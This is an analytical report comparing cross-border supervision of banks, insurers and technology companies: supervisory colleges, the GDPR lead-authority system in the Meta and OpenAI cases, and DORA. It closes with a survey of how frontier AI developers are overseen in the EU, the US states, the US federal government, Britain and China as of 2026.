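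Holthausen and Rønde find that supervisors cannot make the best decisions about closing a bank unless their countries' interests align perfectly, and that decisions improve as those interests align more closely. In a later version of the paper, Rønde and Holthausen find that supervisors will close some banks that should stay open and leave open some that should close. A bank can also exploit the supervisors' disagreement by choosing where to invest to escape closure.

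New Zealand's guarded answer about CBL fits this pattern. The Bank of England's secrecy about BCCI does too, though its motive may not have been purely national, since a run would also have hurt depositors in other countries.

A duty to report does little about the problem, because the reporting supervisor still decides how worried to sound. Joint inspections and direct access to the group's own figures should help more, since they let host supervisors check the report.

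### What happened to 55 banks in the financial crisis

Beck, Todorov and Wagner tested their model on the authorities' interventions in 55 banks in 15 countries between 2007 and 2009. They measured how distressed each bank was three days before the intervention, using the market price of insurance against a default on its debt. A high price suggests the supervisor had waited a long time to intervene. The price averaged 4.17 per cent of the insured debt per year and ranged from 0.52 to 36.26 per cent. The three large Icelandic banks and the American bank Washington Mutual had the highest prices.

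The results fit the model. The price of insuring a bank's debt was 0.78 to 1.3 per cent higher for each additional percentage point of foreign assets or deposits, after allowing for other differences such as the bank's size and capital, and 0.84 to 0.98 per cent lower for each additional point of foreign ownership. For a bank whose debt cost 4 per cent to insure, having 20 percentage points more of its assets abroad would mean a price of about 5 per cent.

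This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size. The foreign shares had no statistically significant correlation with the price until Beck and colleagues allowed for the other differences. The price also reflects whether investors expect a rescue, as well as the bank's condition. Beck and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of foreign business a bank had and how its price moved in the four weeks before intervention.

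Iceland's banks had large foreign deposits and assets but almost entirely domestic shareholders, the combination that should make the home supervisor slowest to intervene. Many of the deposits were in branches, so the host supervisors had little information and even less power to act.

The Belgian bank Fortis shows how a dispute over which supervisor should lead can make a bank's troubles worse. In 2007 Fortis took part in the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN Amro, although it already had solvency problems. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors then disagreed over which of them should lead the supervision of Fortis. When Fortis got into trouble in 2008, the governments first rescued it jointly but soon split it along national lines. According to insiders cited by Beck and colleagues, cooperation broke down when the finance ministers got involved.

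### Do cooperation agreements make banks safer?

*The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) examines whether banks become safer when their supervisors agree to cooperate. An earlier version of the paper describes how the researchers searched official websites and documents for agreements among 93 countries (4,278 pairs) from 1995 to 2013. By the end of that period, 522 pairs, or 12 per cent, had an agreement. The researchers could identify the type for 441 of them. Half of these were supervisory colleges, about a third covered only information sharing and inspections, and the rest dealt with crisis management or created a joint supervisor.

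Researchers calculated what share of each of 197 international banks' foreign business was in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with the bank's home supervisor. If a bank has 60 per cent of its foreign assets in Spain and 40 per cent in Brazil, and only Spain's supervisor has an agreement, the bank's coverage is 60 per cent. They then tested whether each bank became safer as its coverage rose, allowing for changes that affected all banks in the same year.

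Their main measure of safety was the Z-score, which adds a bank's profit to its capital, both as percentages of its assets, and divides the total by how much its profit usually varies. A bank with 9 per cent capital, 1 per cent profit and a usual variation of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of 5, which means its profit would have to fall by five times the usual variation to wipe out its capital.

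A one-standard-deviation rise in coverage (44.5 percentage points) was associated with a 24 per cent higher Z-score. The benefit was limited to the smaller half of the banks, where the Z-score was 53 per cent higher, and within that half to banks with a relatively large share of their assets abroad. Their profits became steadier, but their capital and average profitability did not change significantly.

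Beck and colleagues found no significant benefit for the larger banks. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, they call this a significant downside, because the failure of a very large bank does the most damage. The cause may be complexity rather than size, since dividing the banks by number of subsidiaries gave a similar result. A leading AI developer is a very large company but probably has a simpler corporate structure than a global bank, so it is unclear which group it resembles more.

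Cooperation helped more when the supervisors were strict, especially the home supervisor. The benefit was also more than twice as large where a licensed or certified auditor had to check the accounts. The cheap-talk model would predict this, because audited accounts give supervisors information they can trust without trusting each other.

It is harder to show that cooperation caused the improvement, since some other change may have led to both the agreements and safer banks. Beck and colleagues therefore used countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly to predict cooperation. Countries that vote alike are more likely to sign supervisory agreements, and a bank can hardly influence those votes. The researchers still found a benefit for the smaller banks, although it narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

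The estimated benefit was also larger than before. Beck and colleagues think this is because supervisors cooperate more over fragile banks, which would make cooperation look less useful than it is. But countries that vote alike may also have similar laws or closer trade, and either could affect how safe their banks are. Beck and colleagues accept that they have not conclusively shown a causal effect.

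The data also show only that an agreement existed, not whether supervisors used it well, so a college like AIG's would count the same as an excellent one.

### Where cooperation does not pay

Cooperation can leave a country worse off if a common policy does not suit it. Beck and Wagner (2014), in *Supranational Supervision*, conclude that joint supervision is most likely to be worthwhile when a bank's failure would do a lot of damage abroad and the countries would suffer similar costs from a failure. If one country would suffer badly and another hardly at all, they will want different degrees of strictness. Countries' actual agreements roughly follow this pattern. Pairs of countries with closer financial links were more likely to cooperate, and did so sooner and more intensively, while pairs with greater differences cooperated less.

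Agreements also affect countries that have not signed them. *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) found that an agreement covered on average only 41 per cent of the host countries of the banking groups concerned. In 2008, the Royal Bank of Scotland had subsidiaries in nine countries, but Britain had an agreement only with Mexico. In 2009, Britain signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. These raised the share of the bank's foreign subsidiary assets under agreements from 0.1 to 93 per cent, but left out its subsidiary in Argentina. If the agreements made it harder to take risks in the countries they covered, the bank had a reason to take more risks in Argentina.

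The researchers looked for this behaviour in 113 banking groups with 663 foreign subsidiaries. When coverage in the rest of a group rose by one standard deviation, a subsidiary's lending rose by 20 per cent on average, and it took on more debt relative to its capital. The shift was smaller if the subsidiary's own supervisor was strict or cooperated with the others. *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), the published version, uses 268 agreements and estimates that such shifts distort a country's foreign lending by 21 per cent on average.

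This may explain why cooperation did not make the largest banks safer, since they have subsidiaries in many countries, which gives them more places to put risk. It also means two countries can gain from an agreement partly by leaving a third worse off. Beck and colleagues estimate that if countries took full account of the effects on others, a random pair would be 26 percentage points less likely to cooperate. They suggest that supervisors planning an agreement consult the other countries where their banks operate, or that agreements cover the same countries as the banking group.

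A supervisory college brings supervisors together to oversee one particular insurance group. It may leave out supervisors from countries where the group's local company is small or where secrecy laws are judged inadequate, and the group could move risk to those countries.

### Do the results apply to insurers?

All these studies are about banks, and there appears to be no comparable study of insurance colleges. One of Beck, Todorov and Wagner's comparison groups includes MetLife, a large American life insurer, but as a financial conglomerate among banks.

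The available figures do not show whether supervisory colleges make insurers financially stronger. EIOPA (2023) reported that 64 cross-border insurance groups with colleges had, on average, 225 per cent of their required capital at the end of 2021 and 231 per cent a year later. But higher interest rates had helped the groups' life insurers, and there is no comparison with similar groups that had no college.

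The argument about incentives should apply to insurers too, because it requires only that the supervisor and most of the people who would lose money are in different countries, but the effects may differ considerably in size. Depositors can empty a bank within days, so bank supervisors have more reason to fear that sharing bad news will cause a run. Most policyholders cannot leave so quickly, but an insurer can hide a shortage of reserves for years, as CBL did. Checking an insurer's figures early may therefore matter more than exchanging news quickly.

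### What supervisors found when they reviewed their colleges

EIOPA has monitored insurance colleges particularly closely. It wanted national supervisors to combine their knowledge and become "a strong and equal supervisory counterpart" to centrally run insurance groups (EIOPA, *Report on the Functioning of Colleges*, 2012). It assessed colleges twice a year against detailed criteria and reported the results to its board of supervisors (EIOPA, *Report on the Functioning of Colleges*, 2014). At the end of 2015, 100 insurance groups based in the European Economic Area worked across borders (EIOPA, *Year-end report 2015 on Functioning of Colleges and Accomplishments of Action Plan*, 2016). Foreign business brought in 36 per cent of premiums, mostly from other EU countries.

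Despite all this monitoring, national authorities still differed in how they cooperated over cross-border insurance, according to a peer review reported in Financial Institutions News' *EIOPA* (2020). EIOPA recommended better exchange of information about newly licensed insurers and about insurers' plans to do business in other countries. A host supervisor needs these basic facts before it can ask about anything more difficult. In April 2026 EIOPA revised its guidelines on how college members exchange information, according to XPRIMM's *EIOPA updates guidelines to facilitate information-sharing within supervisory colleges* (2026).

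*EU insurance supervision taking shape, but significant challenges remain* reports that the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, credited EIOPA with an important contribution to a common approach among supervisors. But the Court also called for more robust oversight of cross-border insurers and better supervision of internal models. The EU's binding procedure for approving group internal models has therefore not guaranteed good supervision of them.

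Bank supervisors have reported similar problems. The Basel Committee issued good-practice principles for colleges in 2010 and revised them in 2014. Its 2015 review identified difficulties with sharing information, assessing risks together and preparing for crises (Basel Committee, *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges*, 2017). The review also found that colleges had become important places to discuss broader issues (Regulation Tomorrow, *BCBS progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges*, 2015). The Basel Committee (2015) also valued colleges for helping members understand a bank's risks both worldwide and in its main markets.

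Two years later, the Basel Committee (2017) concluded that colleges had improved in all three areas. But legal limits on sharing information remained, supervisors lacked staff and other resources, and home and host supervisors still expected different things from each other.

The IAIS has repeatedly reviewed its own members, but often on subjects other than cooperation. The IAIS (2024) assessed how 67 jurisdictions supervise insurers' risk management. Most received the grade "largely observed", meaning they had only minor shortcomings. Another IAIS review covered 80 jurisdictions. In February 2018 the association published a report on supervisory colleges and on its policy measures for the insurers whose failure could most endanger the global financial system.

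More targeted assessments have covered 16 large insurance markets. Ten took part in 2022, including the United States, China, Japan, Britain and Germany, according to the IAIS's *Summary of outcomes of the 2025 progress monitoring* (2026), and six more took part in the 2024–2025 round. Besides crisis planning, the IAIS's *Report on the 2025 Targeted Jurisdictional Assessment* (2026) covers how supervisors identify the largest international groups and how they supervise liquidity. Liquidity is worth checking after AIG, but a country can have good liquidity rules and still share little with foreign supervisors.

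Assessments of one country at a time, including those by the International Monetary Fund, can show whether a supervisor has the legal power to share information. They are less able to show whether it would share bad news about an important local company, because that also depends on how the other supervisors would react.

Supervisors wrote all these reviews of colleges except the European auditors' report. They can find out what happened in confidential meetings, which outside researchers usually cannot. But they have reasons to be polite, since they will need each other's cooperation later and may be the next to face a review. One supervisor's favourable judgement of another can also be wrong, as France's approval of AIG's American supervision turned out to be.

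### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

The models, statistics and reviews all suggest that information sharing is a central weakness, but the explanations differ. The Basel Committee attributes the difficulties largely to legal limits, scarce resources and differing expectations. In Holthausen and Rønde's model, supervisors would withhold information even with perfect laws and plenty of staff, as long as their countries' interests differed. The CBL case supports the model, because New Zealand law allowed a fuller answer than Gibraltar received. The "expectation gaps" between home and host supervisors may partly reflect the same conflict of interest.

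The evidence on crises is less consistent. Cooperation over Fortis broke down when the governments had to decide who would pay, as the models would predict. Yet Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner found no sign that agreements became less effective for smaller banks during the financial crisis. Both findings may be right, because an agreement can help supervisors keep a bank safer, which the Z-score measures, without helping them divide the losses if it fails.

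The evidence on the largest banks is harder to reconcile. The Basel Committee considers colleges valuable for supervising the biggest international banks, but the statistics show no benefit for the larger half of the banks studied. The data end in 2013 and the Committee reported improvements in 2017, so colleges for large banks may have become more effective since 2013. Supervisors may also learn a great deal from a college without making the bank measurably safer, or they may overrate meetings they organise themselves. No later study has settled which explanation is right.

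## Lead authorities for technology companies: two EU regimes

Most of the evidence comes from banks and insurers, but the European Union also has two arrangements in which one authority leads the oversight of a technology company across many countries. The first falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and national authorities have already used it against the maker of ChatGPT. The second falls under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and covers technology companies that banks and insurers depend on.

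### How a company gets a lead authority

The GDPR applies in the 27 EU countries and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each country enforces it through its own data protection authority, so a company that uses personal data across Europe could otherwise face thirty investigations of the same conduct. The regulation avoids this with a "one-stop-shop". The authority in the country of the company's main establishment becomes its lead authority, which investigates, drafts the decision and deals with the company. The other authorities can object to the draft.

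The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in Europe. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adds a condition in its *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024). The office counts only if it decides why and how the company uses the data and has the power to have those decisions carried out. If the company makes these decisions outside Europe, it has no main establishment and cannot use the one-stop-shop. The company must prove where it makes them, and the authorities can challenge its account. The EDPB also states that the GDPR does not permit "forum shopping".

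Insurance supervisors choose a lead from a list of unranked factors, and usually nobody can settle the matter if they disagree. The GDPR has a narrower test, and if national authorities disagree about who should lead, the EDPB decides.

According to the EDPB's *Article 65 FAQ* (2021), the other authorities have four weeks to object, with reasons, to the lead authority's draft decision. If nobody objects, the lead can adopt the draft. If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.

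The EDPB then has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. If it cannot reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and its chair breaks a tie. Its decision binds the national authorities, and the lead authority has a month to issue a final decision based on it. An authority that disagrees can challenge the EDPB's decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

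### Meta's €1.2 billion fine

In July 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that American law did not protect Europeans' personal data as well as EU law did. The case began with a complaint by Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist. Facebook, now Meta, kept sending European users' data to the United States after the ruling. Its European company was in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the case over these transfers.

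| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2020 | Ireland opens an inquiry and sends the company a preliminary draft |
| 20 May 2021 | An Irish court order that had halted the inquiry ends |
| 21 February 2022 | Ireland issues a revised preliminary draft |
| 6 July 2022 | Ireland sends its draft decision to the other authorities |
| 29 July to 3 August 2022 | Authorities in Spain, Austria, Germany and France object |
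| 20 September 2022 | Ireland answers the objections but does not change its draft |
| 19 January 2023 | Ireland refers the dispute to the EDPB |
| 13 April 2023 | The EDPB overrules Ireland |
| 12 May 2023 | Ireland adopts the final decision |

The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) explains that the dispute was about whether Ireland should do more than make Meta suspend the transfers. All four objections called for a fine, and Germany and France also wanted an order covering the data that Meta had already sent. Nobody disputed the planned suspension or Ireland's finding that Meta had broken the law.

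Ireland argued that a fine would add nothing useful, because suspending the transfers would hurt Meta far more. It also thought a fine would be disproportionate, since Meta had acted in good faith while the law was unclear. The EDPB rejected this and found that Meta had shown "at least the highest degree of negligence". It instructed Ireland to impose a fine, with a starting point between 20 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum, and to use the turnover of the whole Meta group in the calculation. It also instructed Ireland to make the order that Germany and France wanted.

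The Data Protection Commission (2023) set the fine at €1.2 billion and gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers and six months to stop unlawfully processing the data already in the United States. Meta said it would appeal (JURIST, *Ireland issue €1.2B fine against Meta Ireland for violating EU data protection*, 2023). A new agreement on data transfers between the EU and the United States later eased Meta's duty to comply, according to ISW Legal's *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers* (2023).

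The Irish authority counted four objectors among 47 authorities, although Hamburg had objected on behalf of all the German ones. Objections from four countries were enough to turn a decision without a fine into what was then the largest GDPR fine. Texas warned AIG's lead supervisor about the bond-lending programme in 2007 but had no comparable way to force a response.

But the other authorities could not object until the Irish authority had written a draft, which took 22 months, including the delay caused by the court order. Once the EDPB had the case, it needed only 12 weeks.

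### Is Ireland too slow, or too friendly?

Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers in June 2013. When the EDPB made its decision almost ten years later, Ireland was still handling that complaint in a separate inquiry. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against Ireland over its refusal to investigate a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data. The complaint was filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

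PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) collects these and other criticisms of the Irish authority. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland, partly for tax reasons. Critics argue that companies have in effect chosen a regulator with a heavy caseload and a record of delay. In September 2025 Ireland appointed a new data protection commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, responded that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had imposed on large companies.

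Ireland had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines by July 2024, more than any other country. In 2025 it accounted for €531 million of the €1.15 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, and nearly all of its share came from one decision against TikTok. Other authorities are partly responsible for the size of Ireland's fines, though. In 2021, as in the Meta case, the EDPB made Ireland fine WhatsApp more than it had planned, for a total of €225 million.

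The low collection rate is weaker evidence against Ireland than it looks, because companies were still contesting billions of euros in fines in court. Enforcement is slow elsewhere too. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. Across Europe, only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. A court order caused part of the delay in the Meta inquiry, and some authorities that objected to the draft also praised its legal analysis.

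Still, Ireland has the kind of incentive that causes problems in economic models of bank supervision. It gains jobs and tax revenue from the companies, while only about 1 per cent of the people whose data it protects live there. CBL's home supervisor was in a similar position. This is a good reason not to give a lead authority the final decision, though it does not prove that Ireland is lenient on purpose.

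### Deadlines from 2027

Differences between national procedures had slowed cross-border cases, as McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains. In response, the EU published a regulation on procedure in December 2025 that applies from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025).

The European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) require the lead authority to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues within three months of confirming that it is in charge. They can then comment before the lead reaches a conclusion. If they disagree about the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead must ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. This prevents the lead from avoiding a difficult question by leaving it out of the investigation. The authorities must also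 normally share relevant information within a week of getting it.

The lead must produce a draft decision within 15 months. It can extend this deadline once, by up to 12 months, if the case is complex. If it misses the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to act can take temporary measures in its own country. After objections, the lead has three months to revise its draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB.

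These limits would have had a modest effect on the Meta case. Ireland's 22 months would have exceeded the normal limit but not the extended one. Ireland would have had to refer the dispute by early November 2022, about 11 weeks earlier than it did. A late decision also remains valid. A missed deadline mainly helps the other authorities, which may then act for themselves, and a complainant who goes to court over the delay.

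### How ChatGPT's case moved to Ireland

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and every national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended its ban and ordered OpenAI to make changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media.

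That month the EDPB set up a task force so that national authorities could compare their work on ChatGPT. The task force had no lead authority and could not give orders, which made it more like an insurance college than like the one-stop-shop.

OpenAI had registered an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault. On 15 February 2024 Ireland recognised the company as OpenAI's European establishment and became the lead authority. Other authorities with open cases sent their files to Dublin. The Garante, which had begun formal proceedings three weeks earlier, passed on its documents about continuing violations but kept the case about past ones.

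In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the regulator found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also faulted OpenAI for failing to report the breach, telling users too little and having no system to check their ages.

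OpenAI challenged the decision before the Court of Rome (2026), which annulled all of it on 18 March 2026. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up a main or only European establishment during a case, the case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante argued that this did not apply to violations that ended before Ireland took over. The court rejected this argument because it would then have had to examine the violations just to determine who could judge them.

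The rule makes sense within the one-stop-shop because it stops two authorities from judging the same conduct. But it also lets a company move an investigation to another authority by opening an office, the same problem that AIG's small savings bank raised. The court made no finding about why OpenAI set up its Irish company, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Its author had thought the fine too high but found the underlying violations, which Ireland can still pursue, "difficult to contest on the merits".

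The EDPB's test of where a company really makes its decisions does not necessarily prevent such moves, because the opinion that set out the test does not cover companies with only one European establishment. The court treated OpenAI as such a company. A developer with several European offices would have to show that one of them decided how it used personal data. If staff in San Francisco made those decisions, the developer would have no lead authority, and any national authority could act against it.

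A host authority can still take urgent temporary measures after another authority becomes the lead. Italy's first ban took ten days, while its fine took another 19 months and was overturned in court. When a danger develops quickly, this emergency power may be more useful to a host than the right to object to a draft decision.

### A lead overseer for cloud providers

Many banks and insurers rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one supplier's failure could disrupt them all. DORA addresses this risk. The EU's three financial authorities, which cover banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions, decide together which suppliers are critical. Each critical supplier then has one of the three as its lead overseer, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

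The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers, which names 19, on 18 November 2025. They started with the registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA requires them to consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, how heavily those customers rely on it and how easily they could replace it. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators and telecommunications companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

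A supplier's lead overseer depends on its customers. Suppose a cloud company serves banks with €8 trillion in assets, insurers with €3 trillion and investment firms with €1 trillion. The banking authority leads because the banks have the most assets. The supplier cannot change its lead overseer by moving its European office, as a company might under the GDPR.

Each supplier has a joint examination team, with staff from the EU authorities and from national supervisors of the banks and insurers that use the supplier. Its membership is like a supervisory college's, but the team examines the supplier directly, while a college mostly combines what its members have learned separately.

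Under DORA, a financial company in the EU may use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. The lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU when necessary, provided the supplier consents and the foreign country does not object. If a supplier refuses to provide information, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

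The overseer can only make recommendations about the risks it finds. If a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks and insurers to stop using that supplier. This lets the EU put pressure on an American company without the American government's agreement. But the threat is hard to carry out, because one criterion for calling a supplier critical is that its customers cannot easily replace it.

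It is too early to judge DORA by its results, because the first suppliers had until November 2026 to set up their subsidiaries. An AI developer could in principle join the list if enough banks came to depend on its models. But the lead overseer would examine risks to the financial companies using those models, and would have little reason to look at dangers to anyone else.

### What a binding vote adds

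If a member of an insurance college disagrees with the lead supervisor, it usually has to persuade the lead. Under the GDPR, the lead must answer the objection, and if they still disagree, another body decides. This addresses a lead's tendency to give too little weight to harm abroad, because the authorities where the harm occurs have a vote. It may also make the lead's drafts stricter, since the lead knows the others can get a lenient one overruled.

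A vote on draft decisions would have helped less in the failures of AIG and CBL, where the main trouble was that the lead supervisor did too little for too long. Other authorities can vote only once the lead has produced a draft. The new GDPR deadlines are meant to prevent such delays, but they suit investigations, which have a beginning and an end, better than continuous supervision, in which a supervisor must first notice that something needs a decision.

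A vote also takes time. In the Meta case, ten months passed between Ireland's draft and its final decision. That delay was tolerable in a privacy case, but a process that slow would be useless during a run on an insurer or if a developer were about to release a dangerous model.

The binding vote works because EU law backs it. The GDPR is law in Ireland and required the Irish regulator to follow the EDPB, so the regulator imposed a fine it had argued against. If it had refused, EU courts could have ruled against it. The authorities also enforce the same regulation, so their dispute was over the meaning of a single text. The EU's mediation between insurance supervisors under Solvency II also rests on EU law. An American supervisor leading a college for an AI developer would have no duty to follow a vote by European, Indian or Japanese members unless the United States accepted that duty in law.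 No court has authority over all of these countries.

Supervisors could copy parts of the procedure without such a court. The lead could promise to circulate drafts, give the others a fixed time to object, and answer their objections in writing. That would at least make it harder for the lead to ignore a warning, as AIG's supervisor did. But when Ireland's regulator answered its critics in writing in September 2022, it kept its draft unchanged, and it imposed the fine only after the EDPB ordered it to.

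## How frontier AI developers are overseen across borders in 2026

No authority leads the oversight of any frontier AI developer across borders, and each government applies its own law. The European Union has some of the strongest powers, but it is only a host jurisdiction for the leading American developers. Their home government, the United States, relies mostly on voluntary agreements.

### The EU's AI Office

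The EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now enforces them. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. They have to tell the Commission about such a model once they realise they are building it, and to identify and limit the ways it could cause large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over a model as examples.

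The office starts with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with a provider how to improve the provider's risk assessments and safeguards. If these are not enough, the Commission can demand information, require access to a model or order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the provider withdraw it.

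*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets European Commission officials ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any access the provider gives its own employees. They can make the provider switch off logs that would show what they tested. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if they see signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

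These powers apply to the developer itself as well as its local sales office, because the AI Act places its duties on whichever company supplies the model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate or shut it out of the EU market. But the Commission cannot send inspectors to a head office in San Francisco without American consent.

The European Commission's AI Office is also small. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By comparison, the Federal Reserve had at least 120 people assigned to eight banks in 2014. The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models, and a panel of 60 specialists, most of them academics, advises it, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

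### Laws in the American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries give California some information about internal use that a foreign sales office would be unlikely to reveal, but the law gives officials no power to test a model themselves.

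New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers and succeeded the insurance department that dealt with AIG.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, including six state bills and the EU's Code of Practice, which most providers of the most advanced models have signed. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. They agree less on what counts as a risk. The current state bills cover catastrophes and set high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

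The states also differ on outside testing. A new Illinois law, SB 315, requires it, while California and New York dropped the requirement and ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Several supervisors could therefore work from the same safety framework, but only some would have an independent check on it, and the rest would have to rely on what the company told them.

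### A home government that relies on consent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024, which CAISI has renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions can show what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

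For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, the White House considered going further. Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of a process in which developers would have to prove such models safe before releasing them. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August but did not require this proof of safety, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

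Under this framework, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, administers the framework's classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

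On 29 September, Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it by the name Trump gave it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to put internal controls on its models, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

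Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord Trump called "morally binding" came with no means of enforcement. Independent audits could still help supervisors a great deal, since bank supervisors cooperated better where a certified auditor had to check the accounts. But each AI developer's auditors report to its own board, so a government that wanted their findings would need another way to get them.

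### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but it has no statutory right to do so and depends on the companies' consent.

China has binding rules for its own market. Under measures from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public may have to register their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. According to 凤凰网, China's economic planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

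In October the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public. A foreign supervisor could still query a Chinese chatbot from abroad, but might need Beijing's permission to examine an unpublished model on its own computers.

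| Authority | Information it can obtain | Sanctions | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents and access to models, including weights and code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal of a model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the Code of Practice |
| California | Safety frameworks, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
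| New York, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 72 hours |
| CAISI (United States) | Models that developers agree to submit | None | None |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Models that developers agree to submit | None | None |
| China | Registrations and security assessments | Fines; orders to correct or suspend a service | 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents at most companies |

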